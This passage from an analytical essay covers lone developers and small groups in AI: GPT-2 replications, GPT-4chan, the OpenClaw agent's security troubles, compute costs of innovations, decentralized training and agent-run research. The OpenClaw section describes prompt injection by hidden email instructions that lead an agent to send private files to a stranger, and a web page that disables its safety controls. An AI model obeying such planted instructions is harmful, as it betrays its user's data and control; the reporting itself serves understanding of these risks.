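Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 rather than wait for OpenAI to release its model. In *Addendum*, one of his posts about the project, he says the training took around a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips, which he thought was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Google let researchers use these chips for free. The software may have been the hardest part, judging by his long complaint about Google's documentation in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*.

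Leahy announced in June that he planned to publish the model, and explained why in a long essay. He invited anyone who disagreed to get in touch, and said he would be happy to change course. AI safety researchers and people at OpenAI contacted him, and about a week later he announced that he would not release the model. He still did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he had been persuaded that someone would one day build a system that was, and that developers needed to practise holding back before then.

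Two months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released their own version of GPT-2 and its weights. They estimated the compute at about $50,000. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* points out that this was the value of the cloud time and that the real cost was much smaller. Two Brown faculty members, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, are co-authors, so experienced people did look at the project, though they were part of the team. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, but the students' work had just shown that it wasn't. Cohen also thought that release would help researchers defend against abuse.

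Neither student was penalized, and both went on to do PhDs. Their most lasting contribution was probably the dataset they assembled for the project, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If Leahy had gone ahead, a model of this size would have been available about two months sooner, which probably wouldn't have mattered much. Still, others did not hold back, and the outcome was the same as if this student had ignored the advice he was given. The cost of training such a model has since fallen sharply. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon helped to match the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024)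 gives a figure of around $20 for a GPT-2-class model, but that covers only the smallest version.

### GPT-4chan

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which in 2021 released GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a popular YouTuber with a PhD in machine learning from ETH Zurich, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts that academics had collected from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum known for racism. He then used several automated accounts to post about 15,000 of the model's messages on the same board in a day, without telling users that a machine had written them.

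Kilcher worked without an ethics board. A university would probably have required a board's approval for an experiment that deceived thousands of people. He published a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face, which blocked access to it after more than 1,000 downloads. This was one of the earlier cases of a model-hosting site blocking access to a model.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University then wrote an open letter condemning what Kilcher had done, and more than 300 researchers signed it. They accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, but objected to his exposing an unsuspecting public to the model. They also conceded that the field had no agreed norms for releasing models. Kilcher regarded the project as a prank and thought it had done little harm, given what the board was already like.

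Nobody measured the harm, so he may have been right about it. But he didn't withdraw the model in response to the letter. He didn't lose a job or qualification over it, and copies of the weights stayed in circulation.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who started OpenClaw, is a trained and experienced software engineer. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, reports that he studied software engineering at the Vienna University of Technology, later taught there, and spent 13 years building a company whose PDF software runs on over a billion devices. His exit from the company in 2023 was reportedly worth €100 million, so he could afford to lose up to $10,000 a month on a hobby. He built the first OpenClaw prototype in an hour in November 2025.

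OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. It connects a language model to the user's email, files and web browser, and takes instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. This access makes it useful but quite dangerous. A stranger can send the user an email containing hidden instructions, and if the agent treats these as the user's, it can send private files to the stranger. One researcher calls this mix of private data, untrusted content and outside communication a "lethal trifecta", according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*.

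Steinberger released it without outside review, and for a while he was his own legal and security team. By early February 2026 more than 145,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub. He told an interviewer that he had been close to tears and had thought about deleting it. Problems had already begun to appear:

- In January a hacker showed how to plant a backdoor through the shop where users get add-ons, as 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported.
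- On 31 January the security company Censys counted 21,639 copies that their owners had left exposed to the public internet, according to SecurityWeek (2026).
- A flaw in every version before 29 January let a malicious web page take over the agent, switch off its safety controls and run any command. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) mentions no confirmed widespread attacks, and Steinberger's project had fixed the flaw before researchers published it.
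- In March the journalist Brian Krebs found hundreds of control panels online that leaked passwords and access keys, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

The same month, the Chinese authorities warned state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Some employees were banned from using it and others needed permission. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes official advice to run only the latest version and give it as few permissions as possible. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for developers who built on it. All of these measures applied to users. Only private outsiders got Steinberger himself to make changes. His project fixed the web-page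 flaw that security researchers had found, and he dropped the original name, Clawdbot, at Anthropic's request.

On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project. He wrote on his steipete blog that an agent simple enough for his mother to use would need much more thought about safety. His later account on the OpenClaw website describes something like a real security operation. By 30 April the project had received 1,309 reports of security flaws in under four months, of which it had published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. Nvidia, Microsoft, Tencent and OpenAI were helping, and a second person now worked on releases, which Steinberger had previously handled alone.

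Steinberger also complains that some critics were unfair. In one well-known study, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and reported alarming failures. He objects that they had turned the protections off, though he has an interest in saying so. An audit by the security company Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical, according to an AI-generated summary on ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

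OpenClaw is much safer than it was, and no regulator ordered the improvement. But the improvement came after hundreds of thousands of people had taken an interest in the project, and because large companies had started to depend on it. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) also reports that users complained whenever the maintainers tightened restrictions.

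### What stopped people, and what didn't

Nobody objected to YaRN or Muon. In the other cases the attempts to stop or restrain the developer went as follows:

| Case | Who pushed back | Effect on the developer | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Reddit and other sites | Lost a forum | Continued to spread |
| Clearview AI | Websites, regulators, courts | Fines, a limit on customers, a claim on the company | Still sold to police |
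| GPT-2, Munich | Researchers and OpenAI, privately and online | Changed his mind | Delayed by about two months at most |
| GPT-2, Brown | OpenAI, by its example | None | Released |
| GPT-4chan | Hugging Face, over 300 researchers | Criticism | Copies remained |
| OpenClaw | Security researchers, Chinese authorities | More security work | Safer, and far more popular |

Informal persuasion clearly changed a decision to release only once, and Leahy had made that unusually easy. He announced his plan in advance, asked for objections, respected the people who made them, and gave up very little by changing his mind. The letter about GPT-4chan had many more eminent signatories, but it came too late to affect any decision. Persuasion requires someone to know about a project before it's finished, and most small groups have no reason to tell anyone. OpenClaw is a partial exception. Its critics didn't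 prevent the release, but they kept finding real flaws, and Steinberger had good reason to listen because he wanted to keep improving the software.

The formal sanctions came from platforms, courts and public authorities, not professional bodies, and none took away anyone's right to keep building AI. They affected Clearview most because it had customers, investors and a bank account. An anonymous Reddit user has none of these, which may be why the person who did some of the most obvious harm faced the lightest consequences.

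A licensing exam probably wouldn't have helped in these cases. Steinberger and Kilcher would have passed any reasonable one, and bloc97's formula was good. The threat of losing a licence might have made Kilcher hesitate, if he had needed one to train a model in his spare time. But Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licences for engineers who build commercial AI products. These would cover Clearview and perhaps some of the firms that build on OpenClaw, but not the students, Kilcher or the deepfakes user, who weren't selling anything.

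The rewards for acting alone were also much larger than the penalties. Jordan and Steinberger both later joined OpenAI, and the Brown students' dataset became a standard resource. An ambitious young programmer looking at these cases would reasonably conclude that publishing first is worthwhile.

However, these cases are famous because something went unusually well or badly. Nobody records the optimisers that didn't work or the agents that no one installed. OpenClaw was the 44th project of its kind by Steinberger's own count, and the other 43 are little known. Decisions not to release a system are even less likely to be recorded. Other students may have copied GPT-2 in 2019 and kept it private, in which case persuasion or ordinary caution works more often than the table suggests. These seven cases can't provide the error rate needed to calculate the effect of the unilateralist's curse.

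It's also hard to know what difference each person made. Meta and a hobbyist found the first method for stretching context windows at about the same time, so a company might well have made bloc97's improvement a few months later. Face recognition was already in the research literature.

Nearly all of these people started from something that a much larger organisation had paid for. The deepfakes user relied on Google's software and the students on its chips. OpenClaw is of little use without a capable language model, which usually comes from a large company. bloc97 and Kilcher paid nothing towards pretraining the models they worked with, LLaMA and GPT-J respectively. Their work is good evidence of how cheaply one person can alter a large model, but it gives almost no idea of what building one from scratch would have cost them.

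## Measurements: how much computing power an advance takes

Finding a new method and training a leading model with it take very different amounts of compute. Only the richest small groups could pay for the training. The compute used to find the method is harder to determine, because researchers seldom report how much their experiments took. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates it for many methods from the researchers' own papers.

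Barnett counts compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^21 FLOP is a thousand billion billion operations.

### Thirty-six methods and what they cost

Barnett chose two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in them or their predecessors, such as ways of arranging the network, preparing the text and spreading the work over many chips. This is a better sample than the most-cited papers would be, since many widely cited ideas are never used in a serious model. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison, and added up the results. Where he could, he also recorded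 the combined speed of the chips used.

The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of computation. Most of those nine are faster ways of doing exactly the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that it would be as good. They still needed chips to test the speed, in some cases the equivalent of several hundred H100s.

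These totals are easy to turn into money. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and a well-run training job gets about 40% of that. Eight H100s therefore manage 8 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, and need about 3.6 days for 10^21 FLOP. That comes to 694 chip-hours, or roughly $1,740 at $2.50 an hour. A more recent price is a little higher. Willison (2026) quotes a figure from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of about $73 for 3.04 hours on eight H100s in January, which works out at $3 per chip-hour. At that price 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,100, and some of the experiments on Barnett's list would cost the following:

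| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Time on eight H100s | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes | $19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours | $83 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on how to divide compute between model size and training text | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 380 days | $219,000 |
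| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.2 days | $1,300 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 3.8 years | $800,000 |
| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing, which shares out work within a model | 2024 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 10 days | $5,700 |

Half of the 36 innovations used less than 10^21 FLOP, which is well below the compute thresholds in current law. According to Barnett, about half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow the field dramatically. Some people do propose limits on chips, but these hypothetical caps are also a useful measure of what a small group can afford.

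Barnett considers the two limits separately, but a small group usually faces both at once. By his figures, only about 12 of the 36 innovations needed no more than 10^21 FLOP and no more hardware than eight H100s. Most of the others that needed no more than 10^21 FLOP are methods for spreading training over large clusters, which a group with eight chips couldn't test and wouldn't need. Barnett has no hardware figures for 13 of the innovations, including nine of the eleven that used the most compute, so the share for which eight H100s would have been enough is probably somewhat lower than the half he claims.

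Still, the dozen includes many of the core techniques behind modern language models: the Transformer, rotary position embedding, FlashAttention, and AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser.

The innovations that used little compute are mostly old. All eight innovations from 2024 used at least 10^21 FLOP, and seven used at least 6.6 × 10^22, or about $140,000 worth. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett finds that the FLOP behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while the capacity of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers' spending on a typical innovation has roughly doubled annually.

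If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need a month to do the computation, which would cost about $2.1 million at the current price. Mirendil could pay many times that amount, but almost no hobbyist could afford it.

It isn't clear how much of the growth was necessary. Researchers at large companies have more chips every year and use them. Barnett points out that his totals measure the computing power people used, and that people with less would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier.

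Barnett, for example, lists a change to the base frequency of rotary position embedding, from a September 2023 paper by Meta researchers, at about 10^22 FLOP. The base frequency is the number b in bloc97's formula from earlier that year. Meta's experiments used about $21,000 worth of compute and established much more than bloc97's did, since they involved training models. But anyone who used the paper's compute to judge who could have had the idea would have ruled out bloc97, who had already posted a version of it on Reddit.

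### What the bills leave out

Barnett's totals leave out several things, so the real cost is higher. Papers report the experiments that worked and a few comparisons, but rarely the months of failures before them. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company set two AI coding agents to improve the optimiser for a small language model, using idle chips. Over two weeks the agents carried out about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, a newer relative of the H100. The best result needed 2,930 training steps, against a human record of 2,990. An average run took 1.4 chip-hours, so counting only the winning run would miss almost all of the cost, which was at least $40,000 if an H200 rents for no less than an H100. Human researchers presumably choose their experiments more carefully, but they have failures too.

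The first paper on a method is often not enough to make it useful. Somebody has to show that the method still works in a much larger model, as Moonshot did for Muon. Barnett generally leaves out this later work, and he also leaves out the earlier research each paper builds on.

Barnett's list could not include methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind keep secret. Because these companies work at the largest scale, those methods may have needed far more compute, though nobody outside can check. The list also covers only pretraining, so it excludes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems. That has become a much bigger part of AI development since the last innovation on the list, from December 2024. When Barnett wrote, post-training (everything after pretraining) generally used much less compute than pretraining, so experiments on it may have needed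 less too.

Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry and seven to academics, so affordable compute doesn't mean that outsiders did the work. Both single-author papers came from industry. A company researcher whose experiment costs $83 also has a salary, colleagues who know what has already failed, and a large model in which to use the result. But Barnett relied on the papers that developers cited, so a hobbyist's forum post would have had little chance of being included.

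### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by importance, so byte-pair encoding and the Transformer each count as one. If a few innovations account for most of the progress, having enough computing power to develop half of those on the list may not help much.

The usual measure of an innovation is its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute.

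The gain from a new method, meaning how many times more compute the old method needs to match it, can depend on the size of the model. Suppose that a model's loss (its error in predicting text), excluding the part no model can avoid, is A × C^(−α) with the old method and B × C^(−β) with the new one, where C is the training compute. To match a new-method model trained with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(β/α), so the gain is proportional to C^(β/α − 1). If β is larger than α, the gain grows with training compute. If the two are equal, the gain is the same for a hobbyist as for Google.

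Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, with up to 29 million parameters, and compared them with small LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the amount of compute in use in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. The only other innovation whose benefit grew with scale was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, which contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else in their reconstruction contributes a factor of 2.6. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

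Better algorithms have therefore helped rich developers much more than poor ones. Someone training at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount, would have gained a factor of only about 20 from a decade of algorithmic progress, less than the factor of 32 from better chips. The gains from small improvements also overlap. Multiplying the individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured would give a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements together gave 7.9. A group that combines every published improvement shouldn't expect the full benefit of each.

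The figure of 352 is somewhat uncertain because it is an estimate for about 10^22 FLOP, over a million times more than the 10^16 where the curves begin, so a small error in the exponents could change it a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the progress. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. They didn't test improvements in training data, and their study ends in 2023.

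Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort innovations in a similar way but are more optimistic about research with few chips. They call an innovation compute-dependent if it gives large benefits only with more compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. Among compute-dependent innovations, they estimate from published results a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. The gains from compute-independent innovations are smaller, at about 1.7 each for rotary position embedding and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

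They then tested some of these in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A combination of three compute-independent methods gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model. Two compute-dependent methods made that model worse. One was sparse attention, which saves work by letting each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. Its gain was 0.52, meaning that the model needed about twice as much compute with it as without it. In the larger model, its gain was 0.96.

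Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their framework and conclude that models would continue to improve even if nobody could get more chips. The results are consistent with that, but they are weaker evidence than they sound. The compute-dependent methods only approached break-even, and the large gains come entirely from other researchers' papers. The gain from the three supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8 as the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether that decline would continue, but the gain from a compute-independent method shouldn't fall as the model grows.

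Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible, because the cost of finding a method has little to do with its value to someone with a giant cluster. The two innovations that Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the progress are both on Barnett's list. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule would cost $219,000 today, and had to be expensive because the rule describes how training changes with scale. The experiments behind the Transformer, the most scale-dependent invention of the period, would cost $83, which makes it one of the cheapest to test.

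The Transformer's inventors could see its value partly because it was already much better than its rivals at the size they tried. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other methods might look mediocre or even harmful in small experiments and help only in large ones. Sparse attention may be one example. A group with eight chips would reject such a method. Nobody knows how many of these methods exist, because finding them takes more compute than most researchers have.

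### A contest that costs 54 cents to enter

The speed contest that made Muon well known shows what outsiders can find with small experiments. Contestants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s as fast as they can. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In May 2026, three Yale students set a record of 81.2 seconds as part of a university course, after dozens of failed experiments (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). A run of that length costs about 54 cents at $3 per chip-hour. The students' instructors provided the chips.

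METR also classified the ideas behind the records, with help from an AI model. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work another 3-fold, and contestants' own inventions 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of later records came from new ideas.

Muon is METR's example of a contest idea that spread to very large models. METR warns that what works in a model with 124 million parameters may not matter in one with over 100 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by Gundlach, reports that the contest's improvements taken together worked almost as well in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is encouraging, though a model of that size is still small. But none of the methods clearly becomes more valuable with scale, and Jordan, who founded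 the contest, has said that some of them are unlikely to scale at all. The post estimates progress in the contest at around 1.6-fold a year, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for small models.

Even a constant gain can save a large company millions of dollars, though. Muon's 1.35-fold speed-up saves about a quarter of the compute, which is worth 14 cents on an 81-second run. If the speed-up held at the frontier, it would save $26 million on a run costing $100 million. This helps explain why companies hire people who win such contests.

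### The falling price of an old model

Retraining GPT-2 has become a standard test of how cheap AI is getting. According to figures from Karpathy, quoted by Willison, OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by January 2026 a run costing about $73 produced a slightly better model. The cost fell 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. It has probably fallen further since. RepoPilot, which automatically summarizes software projects, lists a training time of 1.65 hours for 14 March, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

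Only part of this came from better algorithms. Karpathy had already cut the cost to $672 in 2024, and the dark energy post breaks down the fall to that point. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10, and better training text, used more efficiently, for about 3. The remaining factor of a little over 2 came from making fuller use of the chips, though the figures for 2019 are uncertain enough that this last contribution could be negligible.

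The $73 also buys time on chips that few people own. *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, by Bl4ckd09, describes an attempt to do the job with Karpathy's software on one RTX 4070, an ordinary gaming card. After about 465 hours, or nearly three weeks, the 910-million-parameter model reached roughly 59% of the score of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Another 133 hours made it slightly worse. Its developer warns that it is frequently incoherent and can hardly reason, and documents 14 failed attempts to turn it into a chatbot.

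A fall of 2.5-fold a year is also much slower than the 16- to 60-fold yearly fall that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates for matching more recent models. The two figures measure different things, and distillation reduces the computing power needed to catch up with a recent model.

### Running a recent model at home

Individuals can get much closer to the frontier by downloading a model than by training one. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that can run on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, performed as well as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index of several tests, a little over 7 on two exams of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a site where people vote for the answer they prefer.

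Epoch AI assumed that users would compress each parameter to about 4 bits. At that size, an RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes of memory, can hold a model of around 40 billion parameters and a moderately long conversation. The real lag may be longer than the tests suggest, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for well-known tests. Reasoning models, which write thousands of words before answering, also need more memory than Epoch AI allowed for.

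That is still Epoch AI's latest estimate for home hardware, and the lag may have changed since. Its newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, many of which need far more than one gaming card. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first months of 2026. For cyber capabilities the lag was 6 to 7 months in October, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject. The list also includes a test in which GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which an individual could easily afford.

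All this depends on someone else paying for pretraining. The models Epoch AI compared that were small enough to run at home came mostly from companies such as Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. If these companies stopped publishing weights, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would start to grow.

### Pooling chips over the internet

A small group that wanted to pretrain a large model without a company's help could try to borrow chips from many people, but the chips would have to exchange a lot of data. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every site has its own copy of the model and works on different text, and the sites average their proposed changes after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one set of changes takes 144 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per number. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection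 would take more than three hours, and training needs many thousands of steps.

A family of methods called DiLoCo gets around this by letting the sites talk much less often:

1. Each site starts with the same model and trains its copy alone for many steps.
2. It works out how far each weight has moved since the start, compresses this list of differences, and sends it to the others.
3. The sites combine the differences into one update to the shared model, and begin again.

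The copies diverge between exchanges, but in practice the combined update is good enough. Sites can also send the update in pieces while they keep training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that this, combined with rounding each number to 4 bits, cuts the bandwidth needed 100-fold compared with averaging at every step.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a fairly large model, with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join or leave without anyone's permission. Since strangers might send useless or malicious updates, the system checks contributions and rewards good ones. The finished model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

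The training run used little compute by frontier standards. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and a common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model of this size would need roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, although the actual run may have used more or less text. Barnett's figures imply that frontier models took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2025, about 16 to 160 times as much, and the leading models of 2026 have probably taken even more.

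Home computers can't easily join a run of this kind, because each site has to hold the entire model. Pluralis, a company that organises public training runs, divides the model instead. *What is Agora?* explains that each device handles one stage of the model and passes its results to the next, and that several devices duplicate each stage in case one drops out. In an earlier run, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. Its engineers had to cope with slow connections and unreliable machines of very different speeds.

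The company's 8-billion-parameter run in 2026 was open to outside contributors, but they added little computing power. Partway through, in May, the Pluralis dashboard showed chips with a combined peak speed equal to about 28 H100s. Pluralis supplied 92% of this, so outside contributors together provided the equivalent of about two H100s. The run was using only 20.5% of the chips' peak speed, compared with 40% in a good data centre, so it was doing the work of perhaps 15 well-run H100s. Leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

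In September Pluralis tested a newer version of its system by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens. By the same rule of six operations, the training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, at least 2,000 times less than a frontier model of 2025 required. Anyone could buy that much computing from a cloud company for around $10,000.

An even larger model, with 100 billion parameters, drew attention as a sign that training over the internet had arrived, but the hardware was modest. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos began training it at roughly 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre, and describes the chips as globally distributed. But TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* lists 48 A100s in five data centres, all in the United States. These chips have about the same peak speed as 15 H100s, and at the 30%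 utilisation that Cruz reports, they would need about 70 years to perform 10^25 operations. The parameter count shows that the method can handle a model of that size, but is little evidence that anyone has the compute to train it properly.

Getting enough people to lend enough good chips is now a bigger obstacle than slow connections. Large companies can use the same distributed training methods with chips they already own. Google DeepMind (2026) described a version of DiLoCo that connects separate sites at internet-like speeds and combines different generations of chips, so that Google can use spare capacity wherever it is.

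Barnett thinks that progress in distributed training could seriously weaken rules based on compute. A regulator looking for one large data centre might miss a run spread over hundreds of small sites, each with too few chips to attract attention. Current distributed runs would be easier to trace, because they have named organisers who write the software, check the contributions and, in Pluralis' case, supply nearly all the chips.

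## Tests of AI agents as research staff

A small group with enough chips would still have too few people. Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters usually takes at least several dozen specialists, and large companies use hundreds, according to *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some design the network, some clean and mix the training text, and others keep thousands of chips running. If AI agents could do most of this work, one person with enough money might not need a team.

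### Mirendil-Base

Mirendil, a start-up founded by former Anthropic researchers, tested AI agents as research staff in 2026. Mirendil (2026) reported that one researcher, working with agents, pretrained a coding model called Mirendil-Base in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. The model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. The $10 million covered small-scale experiments as well as the final training run, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026).

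Mirendil required the researcher and the agents to start without existing code and barred them from using an existing pretraining framework. They did use general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, and they consulted popular open-source projects. All the training data was public, including code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. Mirendil bought no data and used neither distillation nor synthetic data (text written by another model). Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed faults. The researcher decided what to try, which results to trust and when to step in.

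These rules stop agents from taking the easiest shortcut, copying a stronger model's answers, but not from using what they learned in training. An agent that can write a pretraining system has presumably been trained on a great deal of other people's training code, so "from scratch" means less than it would for a person.

Mirendil tested Mirendil-Base on seven code repositories that appeared after its training, so it couldn't have memorised them. The test measures how well a model predicts the next piece of code, in bits per byte, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* points out that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. At 0.222 bits per byte, Mirendil-Base could compress a megabyte of code to about 28 kilobytes. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, would compress it to 24.

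| Model | Bits per byte on unseen code | Post-trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | Yes |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | No |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | No |

The last column matters because post-training, which turns a raw "base" model into a useful assistant, usually makes it somewhat worse at this kind of prediction. Kimi K3 scored best despite being post-trained, so its real lead is probably larger than the measured one, and Mirendil-Base's real lead over GLM-5.3 is probably smaller. The fairest comparisons are with the DeepSeek and Nemotron base models, which Mirendil-Base beat by 9% and 10%, though it had an advantage there too because it is a coding model and this was a coding test.

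It's hard to say how much such differences matter. On OpenAI's test data, a closely related measure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of only 8% between two models of very different ability. Kimi K3's 13% lead over Mirendil-Base may well be important, though the two gaps aren't directly comparable because the test data are different. Prediction scores also don't show whether a model can write working software.

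Mirendil's low cost is less surprising than the size of its team. In September, another AI company, Magic, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek's base model with about $0.5 million of compute and beaten every publicly available open base model on prediction tests with about $4 million. Magic credits better algorithms. Mirendil also improved its network design, data mix and low-level chip code, so its low cost may be due more to good methods than to agents, although the agents may have helped to find those methods.

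At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, $10 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half of what the smallest frontier runs of 2025 used. Mirendil-Base may therefore fall below the thresholds for the strictest legal duties. Two larger models, which the $10 million doesn't cover, were still in training in October. Mirendil-Base-Large, with 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters, was about 80% finished. Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 to 10 trillion, was about 19% finished, but its score was already almost as good as Large's.

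The researcher also had human colleagues. Mirendil has about 20 staff, many of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Behnam Neyshabur, its chief executive, co-led Google DeepMind's Blueshift team (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*) and later led a group at Anthropic that studied how AI could do research. Harsh Mehta, the other founder, built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated AI research. Few people would be better prepared for this experiment. The company also had $200 million in seed money. It has a product to sell, Lor, which is now in private testing and lets customers set hundreds of agents to write code and run experiments for days.

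One very well-supported person has done this once. Nobody has repeated the project with an average engineer, or with the same researcher working without agents, which would show how much the agents contributed. Still, the result would have been hard to believe two years earlier, and even needing a team of five instead of several dozen people would be a big change.

### A research loop for one chip

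Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which he published in March 2026, is a much cheaper version of the same idea. A person writes instructions in ordinary English and supplies a short program that trains a small language model. An agent then works through a loop:

1. It reads the instructions and the training program, and proposes a change, such as a different learning rate or an extra layer.
2. It edits the program and trains the model for five minutes.
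3. It measures how well the model predicts text kept out of training, in bits per byte.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. It starts again with a new proposal.

The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or nearly a hundred in a night. Eight hours on one H100 costs about $24, plus the cost of running the agent. The agent can't edit the scoring code, so it can't raise its score by changing the test.

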